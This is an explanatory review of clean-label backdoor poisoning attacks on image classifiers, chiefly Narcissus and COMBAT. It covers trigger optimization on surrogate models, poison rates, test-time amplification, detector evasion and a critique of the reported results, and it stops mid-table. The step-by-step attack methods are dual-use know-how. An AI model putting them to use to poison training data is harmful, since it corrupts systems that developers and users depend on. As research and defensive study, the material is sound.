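# Clean-label backdoors with surrogate-optimized triggers at very low poison rates

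## What a clean-label backdoor is and why a few poisoned images usually fail

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bird" or "truck". Developers build one by training a neural network on a large collection of labeled pictures, called the training set. The training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights, a small batch of pictures at a time, until the network's predictions agree with the labels. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants or alters some of the training pictures. The resulting network, called the victim model, classifies ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, the target class. Ordinary testing seldom exposes the backdoor because the developer's test pictures do not contain the trigger.

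The best-known example of the attack is the US street-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which labeled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The attacker was the contractor who trained the network and could change anything about the training. Most later work assumes a weaker attacker who only supplies some of the training images. This is realistic, since developers often scrape images from the web or gather them from many contributors.

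BadNets is a dirty-label attack. It stamps the trigger on pictures from other classes and changes their labels to the target class, so a truck with a small checkered square in one corner is labeled "bird". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard training set of 50,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned pictures were enough.

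The weakness is that anyone who looks at the picture sees a truck labeled "bird". Turner and colleagues tested how easily a defender could find such pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, starting with those whose labels least fit its predictions. A person checking the top 300 would have found about 20 of the poisoned pictures.

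A clean-label attack removes this evidence. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), represents a poisoned example as a pair (T(x), y′), where T adds the trigger to picture x and y′ is the label in the training set. The label y′ is the target class in a dirty-label attack, whatever the picture shows, and the true label in a clean-label attack. A clean-label attacker therefore typically poisons pictures that already belong to the target class, such as pictures of birds labeled "bird".

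### Measures and poison rates

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test pictures from other classes that the victim model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where f is the model and t is the target class. The survey's formula omits the condition y ≠ t, so on ten equally large classes a classifier with no backdoor would score close to 10% just by recognizing the target class's own pictures.

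Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the trigger. Evaluating clean-label attacks requires a third measure, target-class accuracy, which is clean accuracy on the target class alone. Because all the poison is in that class, overall accuracy can hide the damage. On CIFAR-10, a nine-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by less than one point.

The perturbation budget limits how visible the poison may be. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 16. This is an L-infinity bound, which caps the largest single change rather than the total. The budget often applies only to the training images. At test time the attacker may scale the trigger up, assuming that people inspect incoming images less closely than a training set.

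Researchers report the amount of poison in two ways. The global poison rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the whole training set, and the target-class poison rate is the same number divided by the number of training images in the target class. With K classes of equal size, the target-class rate is K times the global rate.

The global poison rate and the target-class rate can differ greatly. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, poisoned 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a global rate of 0.05%. Each class has 5,000 images, so the target-class rate was 0.5%. They also poisoned 50 of the 100,000 images in Tiny-ImageNet, again a global rate of 0.05%, but each of its 200 classes has only 500 images, so the target-class rate was 10%. The abstract of the published version, *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023), reports poisoning less than 0.5% of the target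 class and 0.05% of the training set. That target-class figure describes CIFAR-10; the rate for Tiny-ImageNet was twenty times as high.

The gap between the poison rate for the whole dataset and the rate within the target class is wider on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) poisoned 0.05% of the dataset, all from the target class, which is about 640 pictures, or half the class. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists both rates for each of its experiments.

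| Training set | Pictures in target class | Poisoned pictures | Global rate | Target-class rate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | Zeng and colleagues |
| ImageNet | about 1,280 | about 640 | 0.05% | about 50% | Souri and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | Yang and colleagues |
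| CelebA-8 (faces) | 46,088 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.043% | Yang and colleagues |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 1,300 | 520 | 0.40% | 40% | Yang and colleagues |

The size of the target class limits the global poison rate. An attacker who poisons only that class cannot exceed 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet or 0.1% on ImageNet, even by altering every picture in it. A very low global rate on a training set with many classes may therefore be weak evidence that an attack is stealthy. The most useful measure depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who contributes a few pictures to a huge collection cares about the number of poisoned images. But a global rate of 0.05% on ImageNet can mean replacing half of one class, which is much harder than one would expect from such a low rate.

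### Why the network ignores the trigger

The obvious clean-label attack is BadNets without the relabeling. The attacker stamps an arbitrary pattern on some bird images and leaves them labeled "bird". This fails because the images already contain everything the network needs to predict "bird". Beaks, wings and feathers appear in thousands of unpoisoned images with the same label, so the trigger adds almost no information.

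Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labeled class. Each image pushes up the score of its labeled class in proportion to 1 − p. If the network already recognizes birds and gives a poisoned bird p = 0.99, the push is 0.01, and little of it goes toward learning the trigger. A dirty-label image, such as a truck labeled "bird", might get p = 0.01 and a push of 0.99, about a hundred times as strong. The trigger is the only thing the mislabeled trucks share that would explain the label, so the network learns the trigger. A clean-label trigger does get some of the push early in training, before the network knows what birds look like, which helps explain why large amounts of clean-label poison can work.

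At test time, the trigger also has to override the features of a truck or a dog, which a weak association between trigger and class can't do. Turner and colleagues saw this when they obscured the content of their poisoned images with random noise before adding the trigger. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot made it ineffective. Their explanation is that a network trained on images with no recognizable content learns to rely on the trigger only when no other recognizable features are present.

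Zeng and colleagues compared dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, using 25 poisoned images and "bird" as the target class. Dirty-label BadNets reached an ASR of 88.12%. The clean-label version, with the same trigger, reached 2.60%, compared with 0.44% for a model trained without poison. A second attack, which blends a faint pattern over the whole image, fell from 77.99% to 1.40% with correct labels instead of wrong ones. The BadNets patch was fully visible in both versions, so a faint trigger can't explain its drop.

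Attacks with false labels can also fail. With 50 poisoned images on Tiny-ImageNet, dirty-label BadNets had an attack success rate of only 0.39%. Any arbitrary trigger is hard to implant with very few poisoned images, and correct labels make it much harder.

Poisoning more images makes the attack more successful but lowers the model's accuracy on clean images of the target class. When Turner and colleagues stamped the BadNets trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, the clean-label baselines exceeded 90% ASR after about 70% of the class, or 3,500 images, had been poisoned. At that point, accuracy on clean images of the target class had dropped from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, a difference that a developer would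 notice by comparing accuracy class by class. Accuracy drops because the network relies on the trigger, which is also why the attack works. A network that has learned to recognize birds by the trigger does worse on birds without one. When Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class, the model misclassified all of that class's clean test images.

But the result depends heavily on the trigger pattern. In 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and a budget of 10/255. The ASR was 0.64% with random noise as the trigger and 95.72% with a pattern they had designed for the purpose. So a clean-label attack can work with few pictures, and the failure comes from using arbitrary triggers.

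### Earlier remedies and the data they need

Bird features can make the trigger redundant, so Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack spoils those features. It changes each chosen picture so that it is hard to classify but still looks like a bird to a person, then adds the trigger. One version blends the picture toward another class with a generative network, a model that produces synthetic images. The more effective version uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to maximize the error of a classifier the attacker has trained separately. With a fully visible trigger and 75 poisoned pictures, this version passed 50% ASR on half of the CIFAR-10 classes. With a fainter trigger, it needed about 300 pictures, which is 6% of the class and 0.6% of the training set. Throughout training, the victim model's loss on the poisoned pictures stayed high whenever the researchers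 removed the trigger, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them correctly.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) keeps the trigger out of the training set. The attacker alters a target-class picture, within a budget of 16/255, until its features (the numbers a network computes before choosing a class) are close to those of a picture from another "source" class with the trigger pasted on. A network trained on the altered pictures learns to assign that region of feature space to the target class, so it classifies triggered source pictures as that class too. In the main experiment, the victim retrained only the last layer of a known, pre-trained network to separate two ImageNet classes. Adding 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones cut accuracy on triggered source pictures from 98.7% to 43.7%. The attacker needs pictures from both classes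 and, above all, the victim's own pre-trained network. When Souri and colleagues applied the method to networks trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its ASR averaged about 4%. The label-consistent attack did no better in their tests, though they had reduced its trigger's opacity to fit the 16/255 budget.

Souri and colleagues matched gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights, instead of features. Sleeper Agent alters target-class pictures so that a training step on them points the same way as a step that would teach the network to put triggered source pictures in the target class. It does this by minimizing one minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The attacker computes both on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim and periodically retrains on the poisoned data to keep it close to what the victim will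 become. The method poisons the pictures with the largest gradients, since those move the weights most. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned pictures (1% of the training set, 10% of the class) gave an ASR of 85.27%, and 50 pictures gave 24.71%. On ImageNet, poisoning half a class gave 44%. These rates were measured only on triggered pictures from a single source class, with a victim and surrogate of the same architecture. When the attacker used one surrogate and the victim had a different architecture, the CIFAR-10 figure dropped to about 30%.

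All of these attacks need data from outside the target class. The label-consistent attack needs a classifier or generator trained on the other classes as well, the hidden-trigger attack needs source images and the victim's feature extractor, and Sleeper Agent needs source images and a surrogate trained on the victim's training data. Zeng and colleagues gave each attack the data and models it needed and tested it on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. The attack success rate was 3.21% for the label-consistent attack, 4.87% for the hidden-trigger attack and 6.00% for Sleeper Agent.

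Many real contributors control far less of the training data and know less about the rest. For example, a user who uploads photographs to a face-recognition system controls the pictures of only one class and may not know which other people the system will cover. Zeng and colleagues attribute the three attacks' need for so much poison to the attacker choosing the trigger without considering what the target class looks like.

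## Narcissus: a trigger optimized toward the target class

Earlier clean-label attacks start with an arbitrary pattern and then look for a way to make the network learn it. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that a pattern that already raises the network's score for the target class should need far fewer poisoned pictures. Their attack, Narcissus, computes such a pattern from pictures of that class. They posted the work in April 2022 and published it at the ACM SIGSAC Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2023.

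Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker is one contributor among many, who has some pictures of the target class and knows the general task, such as face recognition, but doesn't know the other classes. Knowing the task lets the attacker collect similar pictures from public sources, such as photographs of strangers from the web. Zeng and colleagues call these pictures public out-of-distribution data because they relate to the task but come from classes absent from the victim's training set. In their 2022 abstract, they described the attack as needing only examples of the target class. Their 2023 abstract more accurately lists the public data as well, since the method uses both.

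### The objective

The attacker first trains a surrogate model and then looks for the pattern δ that solves

δ* = arg min (δ in Δ) Σ (x in D_t) L(f_sur(x + δ), t)

Here D_t is the attacker's set of target-class pictures, x is a picture in D_t, t is the target label, f_sur is the surrogate, and L is the cross-entropy loss. Δ is the set of patterns the attacker allows, which in the main experiments is every pattern within a budget of 16/255. The arg min is the pattern in Δ that makes the sum smallest.

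This optimization holds the surrogate's weights fixed and lowers the loss by adjusting a pattern δ on the pictures, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights. Because the attacker adds the same δ to every picture, the pattern has to raise the surrogate's confidence in "bird" across all the birds at once, and quirks of single photographs mostly cancel out.

Zeng and colleagues first write the objective with the victim model, which they call the oracle model, in place of the surrogate. In practice the attacker has to use a surrogate, because the developer trains the victim model, partly on the attacker's pictures, only after the attacker has designed the trigger.

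The formula includes no images of trucks or dogs, although the trigger has to make the model classify them as birds at test time. It also leaves out training on poisoned data, so the attacker never optimizes the attack success rate directly. Zeng and colleagues expected a pattern closely tied to the target class to do well anyway, and they tested this by experiment.

### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers and a model far simpler than a real network. Suppose the surrogate computes its score for "bird" as a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each). The inputs range from 0 to 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.01.

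With a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063, the best trigger raises each input by 0.063 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.063 where the weight is negative. Every input then adds to the score, and the total gain is

3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255 ≈ 1.93.

If the attacker amplifies the trigger three times at test time, the gain is about 5.78.

An arbitrary pattern moves the score much less than the optimized trigger, even when both change each pixel by the same amount. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and the pattern's signs are random, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.035 in either direction. The optimized trigger moves it 55 times as far.

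A classifier turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so adding 1.93 to the bird score multiplies the odds of "bird" by about 6.9, and adding 5.78 multiplies them by about 325. Suppose a picture of a truck has a truck score 5 points above its bird score, and the trigger doesn't change the truck score. At training strength, the trigger cuts the lead to 3.07 and the model still predicts "truck". At triple strength, the bird score is ahead by 0.78 and the model predicts "bird".

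This assumes that the attacker knows the victim model's weights, but a victim trained separately will have different ones. If the trigger's signs matched those of the victim's weights on 60% of the inputs and opposed them on the rest, the gain would be only a fifth as large, at 0.39, or 1.16 when amplified. Poisoning can make up the difference, because each training step on a poisoned bird image moves the bird weights a little toward that image, including its trigger. The same happens with an arbitrary trigger, but its gain starts from about zero.

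### What "inward-pointing" means

Each picture corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per input value. The network divides this space into regions, one for each class. An ordinary adversarial perturbation pushes a truck picture across the nearest border into the bird region. The position of that border depends as much on the trucks as on the birds, so an attacker needs to know about both to compute the push.

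The Narcissus objective starts from birds and pushes them further from the border. Zeng and colleagues call the trigger inward-pointing because it represents a direction toward the inside of the target class. They expect this direction to depend mainly on where the target-class pictures lie and only slightly on the borders with other classes. That would explain why a surrogate trained on the wrong neighboring classes works well enough, and why their triggers also worked when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures.

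The explanation is plausible, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the cross-entropy loss falls when the bird score rises relative to the other scores, so the surrogate's other classes affect the trigger, even though they are not the victim's classes. The formula doesn't guarantee that this effect is small, which depends on how real networks behave.

The linear example shows the other weakness. The direction that pushes birds deeper into the bird region also pushes trucks toward it, so the trigger would move trucks toward "bird" even if no training data were poisoned. The inward direction and the direction across the border can differ only in a network that responds differently to the same change in a bird picture and in a truck picture. Real networks do this, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure how much. They illustrated the idea with a schematic drawing and supported it with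 the transfer results.

A reader asked Yi Zeng, the first author, whether Narcissus is a backdoor or just a universal adversarial perturbation, one pattern that makes an unpoisoned model misclassify most inputs. Zeng answered that the trigger has no effect when the attacker poisons nothing (*Little Understand*, a thread RorschachChen opened in 2022 on the project's GitHub page). He added that universal perturbations are usually optimized on pictures of other classes, while Narcissus uses pictures of the target class, and that effective universal perturbations mostly depend on the particular model under attack.

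Zeng's answer included no figures. A zero-poison control would settle the matter by applying the same trigger, at the same strength, to a model trained only on clean images. The main results in the 2022 version include a clean CIFAR-10 model with an ASR of 0.44%, but Zeng and colleagues don't specify which trigger they applied to it, and each attack in the comparison uses its own trigger.

If the trigger does need poison, it's puzzling how the poison works. The network learns little from pictures it already classifies well, which is why the label-consistent attack made its poisoned pictures harder to classify, but Narcissus makes them easier. In the toy example, a clean bird with p = 0.90 gives a push of 0.10. Adding the trigger raises p to about 0.984 and cuts the push to 0.016, about a sixth as much.

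Something other than a strong push must therefore be helping the trigger. In RorschachChen's thread, Zeng describes the trigger as an optimized feature that was never in the target class but represents it so well that the trained model keeps it as a robust sign of the class. Perhaps thousands of clean bird images train the network to respond to bird features, and a few poisoned ones are enough to make it treat the trigger as another bird feature. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment in the 2022 version tests it in isolation. Zeng and colleagues end by leaving the reason for the attack's strength to future theoretical work.

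### The attack in four stages

The attacker first builds the surrogate by training a network on the public data until it has fully learned that task, which gives it general low-level features such as edges and textures. The attacker then tunes it briefly on pictures of the target class so that it also learns what distinguishes that class. Zeng and colleagues call this tuning "poi-warm-up".

Training once on the public data and the target class together works about as well. Training in two steps takes less compute for an attacker who wants to switch targets, because only the short tuning on the target class has to be repeated. The tuning has to stay short because it minimizes the same loss on the same pictures as the trigger optimization. If it drives that loss close to zero, there is little left for the trigger to improve.

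The second stage computes the trigger by projected gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function within a limit. The trigger starts as all zeros. At each step, the attacker adds the current trigger to a batch of target-class pictures and calculates how a small change to each of the trigger's values would change the surrogate's loss on each picture. The attacker then averages these results over the batch and adjusts the trigger slightly to lower the average loss.

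The attacker then projects the trigger back onto the allowed set. For a budget of 16/255, this means clipping. If a step takes a value to 0.071, the attacker resets it to 0.063, and values within the limit stay the same. In the linear example, every value would keep moving in one direction until it reached the limit, which gives the pattern described above. In a real network, the gradient changes as the trigger grows, so the method needs many small steps.

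The attacker can also adapt the method easily by replacing the clipping in the projection step with a different constraint. Zeng and colleagues did this twice, once to produce smoother triggers that would be harder for a detector to spot and once to produce a small patch for physical objects.

In the third stage, the attacker picks a few target-class images at random, adds the trigger, leaves the labels unchanged and gives the images to the developer. Narcissus adds the same pattern to every image, unlike Sleeper Agent, which alters each one separately. The developer then trains the model as usual, with no further involvement from the attacker.

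The attacker poisons far fewer images than the set D_t used to optimize the trigger contains. In the experiments, D_t is the target-class part of the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 bird images, of which the attacker poisons only 25.

The fourth stage is the attack. The attacker scales up the trigger, typically by a factor of three, and adds it to any image they want the model to misclassify. A trigger limited to 16/255 in training can now reach 48/255. Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody will inspect the inputs, because a deployed system, such as the camera software in a self-driving car, must respond immediately.

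Other clean-label attacks also use stronger triggers at test time. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the label-consistent attack, the hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent all limited perturbations to 16/255 in training, then used triggers of up to 255/255, the maximum possible change. By this measure, Narcissus has the faintest test-time trigger of the four.

But the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so it favors triggers that spread small changes across the whole image. A 3 × 3 pixel patch changes 27 values by at most 1 each, while the amplified Narcissus trigger can change all 3,072 values by up to 0.188. In L2 norm, the patch comes to at most 5.2 and Narcissus to at most 10.4. Neither norm determines which trigger a person would notice first, so "smaller perturbation" here means only a smaller maximum change to any pixel value.

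### Main results

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and PubFig, which contains photographs of 83 public figures. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, as both surrogate and victim. The victim trained from scratch with the usual augmentation, which randomly crops, rotates or flips pictures to make the model more robust. They averaged the results over three runs with different random choices of pictures and amplified the trigger threefold at test time.

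| | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | bird | one singer | bullfrog |
| Public data for the surrogate | Tiny-ImageNet | CelebA (faces) | Caltech-256 (objects) |
| Poisoned pictures | 25 of 50,000 | 3 of 12,454 | 50 of 100,000 |
| **Narcissus ASR** | **97.36%** | **99.89%** | **85.81%** |
| Best clean-label rival, ASR | 6.00% | 1.55% | 4.00% |
| Best dirty-label rival, ASR | 88.12% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
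| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | 95.59% | 93.64% | 64.82% |
| Clean accuracy, Narcissus model | 95.20% | 93.28% | 64.65% |
| Target-class accuracy, unpoisoned model | 93.60% | 96.87% | 70.00% |
| Target-class accuracy, Narcissus model | 94.10% | 95.62% | 70.00% |

Narcissus far outperforms the other clean-label attacks, even though the comparison, if anything, favors them, since three of them had data from every class. The hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent also had an easier test, because their triggers only had to work on pictures from one source class, while the Narcissus trigger had to work on pictures from all classes.

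The comparison tests the other methods at a poison rate they weren't designed for. Sleeper Agent, for example, needed 500 poisoned images, twenty times as many, to do well on CIFAR-10 in its own tests. The table is good evidence of what works with a few dozen poisoned images, but it doesn't rank the methods in general.

On CIFAR-10, Narcissus beat even the dirty-label attacks, which can use false labels. Its advantage over them was far larger on the other two datasets. Zeng and colleagues think PubFig suits the attack because all its pictures are faces. With so little variety, it's easier to find a pattern that strongly marks one person and doesn't conflict with the features of the others.

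The size of the PubFig pictures also helps the attacker. Each is 224 × 224 pixels and so has 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, which leaves more room to spread a faint pattern. The linear example overstates this benefit, because its gain grows with the number of inputs for a given average weight, while a network with more inputs usually gives each one less weight.

PubFig is a small dataset, with 12,454 photographs of 83 people, so three pictures are around 2% of an average class of about 150. The result is still striking, because a user who uploads a few photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system controls at least that many.

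Narcissus reduces ordinary accuracy too little to reveal the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was half a percentage point higher with the poison than without it. That is five of the class's 1,000 test pictures, which could easily be chance variation between runs. Because it poisons so few pictures, Narcissus avoids the loss of target-class accuracy that arbitrary triggers cause.

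The target-class figures for the other two datasets are much coarser. On PubFig, the unpoisoned model's 96.87% matches 31 correct answers out of 32, and on Tiny-ImageNet every target-class figure is an even number, as it would be with 50 test images. With so few images, a single one changes the figure by two or three points, so a small real loss in the target class might not show up, though a developer with the same test images wouldn't find it either.

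Each dataset's figures also come from a single target class. The Tiny-ImageNet result is for bullfrogs alone, although Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that the trigger sends test pictures to any desired class. Results can vary a lot between target classes, as they did when Turner and colleagues tested the clean-label BadNets trigger on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. An optimized trigger may well vary less, but the table doesn't include the other target classes needed to check this.

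The Tiny-ImageNet result is also the hardest for outsiders to check. In RorschachChen's thread, a user wrote in November 2022 that they had followed the description but could not get similar results, and asked for the code. Zeng first replied that the released code covered Tiny-ImageNet. When the user pointed out that it covered only CIFAR-10, he agreed and promised to upload the rest the following week. Two years later, another user asked for the code for the other two datasets. One anonymous user's failure is weak evidence against the result, since small differences in training can make an attack like this fail. Still, the 85.81% depends more on the original team's own report than the CIFAR-10 figure does.

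### How much depends on the strength of the trigger

Zeng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different perturbation budgets, keeping the number of poisoned images at 25. The attack success rate generally rose with the budget, while clean accuracy and target-class accuracy hardly changed. Even with a budget of 2/255, the success rate averaged 30.6% (± 8.12 points) over three runs, which they describe more cautiously in the text as higher than 20%.

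People can't normally see a change as small as 2/255. In the toy example, the trigger would add 0.24 to the bird score, or 0.72 when amplified. An ASR of about 30% is much lower than 97%, but it is more than nine times the 3.21% that the label-consistent attack achieved with eight times the training budget. Defenders therefore can't rule out this kind of poison by looking through the training pictures. The ASR varies widely between runs, however, and three runs are too few to pin down the average.

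Amplifying the trigger at test time matters as much as the budget. In the GitHub thread, a reader called this step critical but controversial and asked what happened without it. Zeng replied in September 2022 that the ASR on PubFig would drop by about 60% but would still be higher than the others'. Since the ASR started at 99.89%, that would leave about 40%, whether he meant percentage points or a relative drop.

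So on PubFig, more than half of the headline success rate comes from making the trigger stronger at test time. The rate without amplification is still well above the 1.55% of the best clean-label rival and somewhat above the 30.17% of the best dirty-label one. Zeng didn't report the unamplified rate for CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet. Comparing Narcissus with another attack therefore requires the amplification factor as well as the ASR, and later teams that re-measured Narcissus didn't all use the same factor.

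The assumption that an attacker can amplify the trigger is fair when they upload pictures to a website, because they control every pixel. It is weaker where a person reviews the inputs or software screens them for unusual patterns, because a stronger trigger is easier to notice. It fails when the picture comes from a camera the attacker doesn't control.

### The physical-world demonstration

Zeng and colleagues also tried to make Narcissus work in front of a camera. The digital trigger is unsuitable for this because it covers the whole image, including the background, and an attacker can't apply a pixel change of 16/255 to everything a camera sees. Cameras also shift colors and lose fine detail, and the object may appear at any angle and in any part of the frame.

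They therefore restricted the trigger to a square of 8 × 8 pixels, about 1.6% of the area of a 64 × 64 Tiny-ImageNet picture. To keep the patch effective when photographed, they used expectation over transformation, which optimizes the patch's average performance over many random variations in its position and angle, with slight changes in color. The resulting pattern raises the target score under most of these variations, but it is usually weaker under any single one than a patch optimized for that one alone.

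Zeng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of three poisoned training sets. Each set had 50 bullfrog pictures with a patch at a random position and angle. The patch was the Narcissus trigger in one set, a plain white square in another and a square of random noise in the third. They then tested each model with its trigger displayed on an iPhone 13 screen. Only the model trained on the Narcissus patch switched its prediction to "bullfrog". They didn't amplify the trigger, because the attacker can't control the exact pixel values that a camera records.

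This evidence is thin. Zeng and colleagues present the outcome as screenshots and a video, and report no attack success rate. They don't give the number of objects, distances or lighting conditions they tried, so a reader can't tell whether the patch works reliably or only in a favorable setup. The demonstration shows only that the effect can happen, for one target class and one trained model per trigger.

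It also doesn't show how much the poison contributed. An optimized patch can sometimes fool an unpoisoned model, and the white square and random noise don't test for that because neither was optimized. The missing control is a test of the Narcissus patch on a clean model. Zeng said that the trigger does nothing without poison, which might cover the patch too, but he was answering a general question about the attack.

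A patch also gives up some of the stealth of the original attack. The labels are still correct, so checking for mislabeled pictures won't reveal the attack. But if a patch is distinct enough for a camera to pick up from a phone screen, a person looking at a training picture of a frog would probably notice it.

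## COMBAT: training the trigger and the surrogate together

Narcissus computes its trigger on a surrogate trained only on clean images, but the victim model trains on poisoned ones too. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) trains the trigger and the surrogate together to try to close this gap. Its attacker has an advantage over the single contributor in Narcissus, because they supply the victim's whole dataset, by selling it or releasing it publicly, and so have images of every class.

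### The circular problem

The attacker wants the trigger that works best on the victim model. But that model is trained on data that already contains the trigger, so it doesn't exist when the attacker has to choose. Huynh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

A clean surrogate avoids the problem, but it can mislead the attacker if poisoning changes which pattern works best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pattern A raises a clean model's score for the target class by 2 points and pattern B raises it by 1. A model trained on poisoned images learns B more readily, so B raises its score by 6 points and A by only 4. An attacker who relies on a clean surrogate would choose A, even though B works better on the poisoned model.

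Solving the problem exactly would require training a new model to completion for every candidate trigger, which would take far too much computation. COMBAT instead alternates between small updates to the trigger and the surrogate.

### Alternated training

COMBAT's trigger is a neural network, called the generator, that takes a picture and produces noise to add to it. The generator is a U-Net, which compresses an image and then expands it back to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. For each pixel value it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the attacker multiplies by a strength η (10/255 in the main experiments). Unlike Narcissus, which adds the same pattern to every picture, COMBAT adds different noise to each one.

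Huynh and colleagues remove the finest detail from the noise, add it to the picture, and slightly blur the result to get past detectors that look for such detail. At a sharp edge, the blur can shift a pixel value by much more than 10/255, so the quoted strength applies only to the noise and is not an L-infinity bound on the whole change.

The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures and add the current trigger to some of those in the target class, keeping their labels.
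2. Adjust the surrogate's weights slightly to reduce its loss on this mixed batch, as the victim's developer would.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the generator slightly, so that the surrogate is more likely to assign triggered pictures to the target class.

After the joint training, the attacker discards the surrogate, uses the generator to poison part of the real target class, and hands over the dataset. To attack a model trained on this dataset, the attacker runs a new picture through the same generator.

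This is an approximation because each generator update ignores how the surrogate will learn from the new trigger. The generator can adjust to that only after the surrogate's next step. Nothing guarantees that the two networks settle on the best trigger, or that a victim trained from scratch on the finished poison will end up close to a surrogate trained on a constantly changing one. Huynh and colleagues rely on experiments to show that it usually does.

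Sleeper Agent also updates its surrogate, but its trigger is an arbitrary patch that never changes.

### The three loss terms

The generator's loss for a picture x with true label y is

L(f(G(x)), c) + 0.02 · ‖noise‖₂ + 0.8 · L(h(G(x)), y)

where G(x) is the picture with its trigger, f is the surrogate, c is the target class, h is a second classifier trained only on clean pictures, and L is the cross-entropy loss.

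The first term, which makes the attack work, is small when the surrogate assigns the triggered picture to the target class. Because it covers pictures from all classes, it comes close to optimizing the attack success rate directly, unlike the Narcissus objective.

The second term is meant to keep the noise faint, but it probably has little effect beyond the limit η already sets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 10/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 2.2, so this term adds at most about 0.04 to the loss.

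The third term, the adversarial avoidance loss, is small when the clean classifier h still gives the triggered picture its true label. Huynh and colleagues added it because without it the generator produced adversarial noise, which made models misclassify pictures even if nobody had poisoned their training data.

Suppose a truck picture carries a trigger meant to produce "airplane". If h still gives "truck" a probability of 0.95, the third term adds about 0.04. If the trigger also fools h and the probability of "truck" falls to 0.05, the term adds about 2.4. The loss is lowest when the trigger makes f predict "airplane" and leaves h unaffected. The main systematic difference between f and h is that f has trained on poisoned pictures, so the loss favors triggers that depend on that poisoning.

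### What a moving surrogate adds

The avoidance loss makes little sense without alternated training. If the surrogate stayed clean, f and h would be two clean classifiers for the same task, and the generator would have to fool one without fooling the other. Noise that fools only one exploits the quirks of a single network and probably won't work on the victim.

Huynh and colleagues compared alternated training with a simpler version that trains the generator against a fixed surrogate, which was trained on clean data. Alternated training did clearly better on CIFAR-10 at several noise strengths, and they stress its advantage when the trigger is small. They show the results in a chart, without exact figures.

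The ablation is more informative about COMBAT than about Narcissus, because the fixed-surrogate version differs from Narcissus in still using COMBAT's generator and pictures from every class. Huynh and colleagues also don't say whether this version kept the avoidance loss. If it did, the conflict between f and h would have weakened it. If it didn't, much of its success may have come from adversarial noise, and the chart compares two different kinds of attack.

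The COMBAT paper also tests Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned, leaving out Narcissus's threefold amplification at test time because COMBAT doesn't amplify. At 10/255, Narcissus reached an ASR of 89.09% and COMBAT 97.73%. At 4/255, Narcissus reached 70.12% and COMBAT 83.20%, so COMBAT's lead grew from about 9 points to 13. This fits the idea that training the surrogate alongside the trigger helps most when the trigger is faint. But the two attacks differ in many other ways, so the lead can't be attributed to alternated training alone.

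### Results at a 5% poison rate

Huynh and colleagues tested COMBAT on CIFAR-10, on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes (ImageNet-10), and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. For CelebA, they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, smiling and a slightly open mouth) into eight classes. The surrogate was a ResNet-18, and they trained victims with the same architecture and with three others.

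| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures (5% of the training set) | 2,500 | about 650 | over 8,000 |
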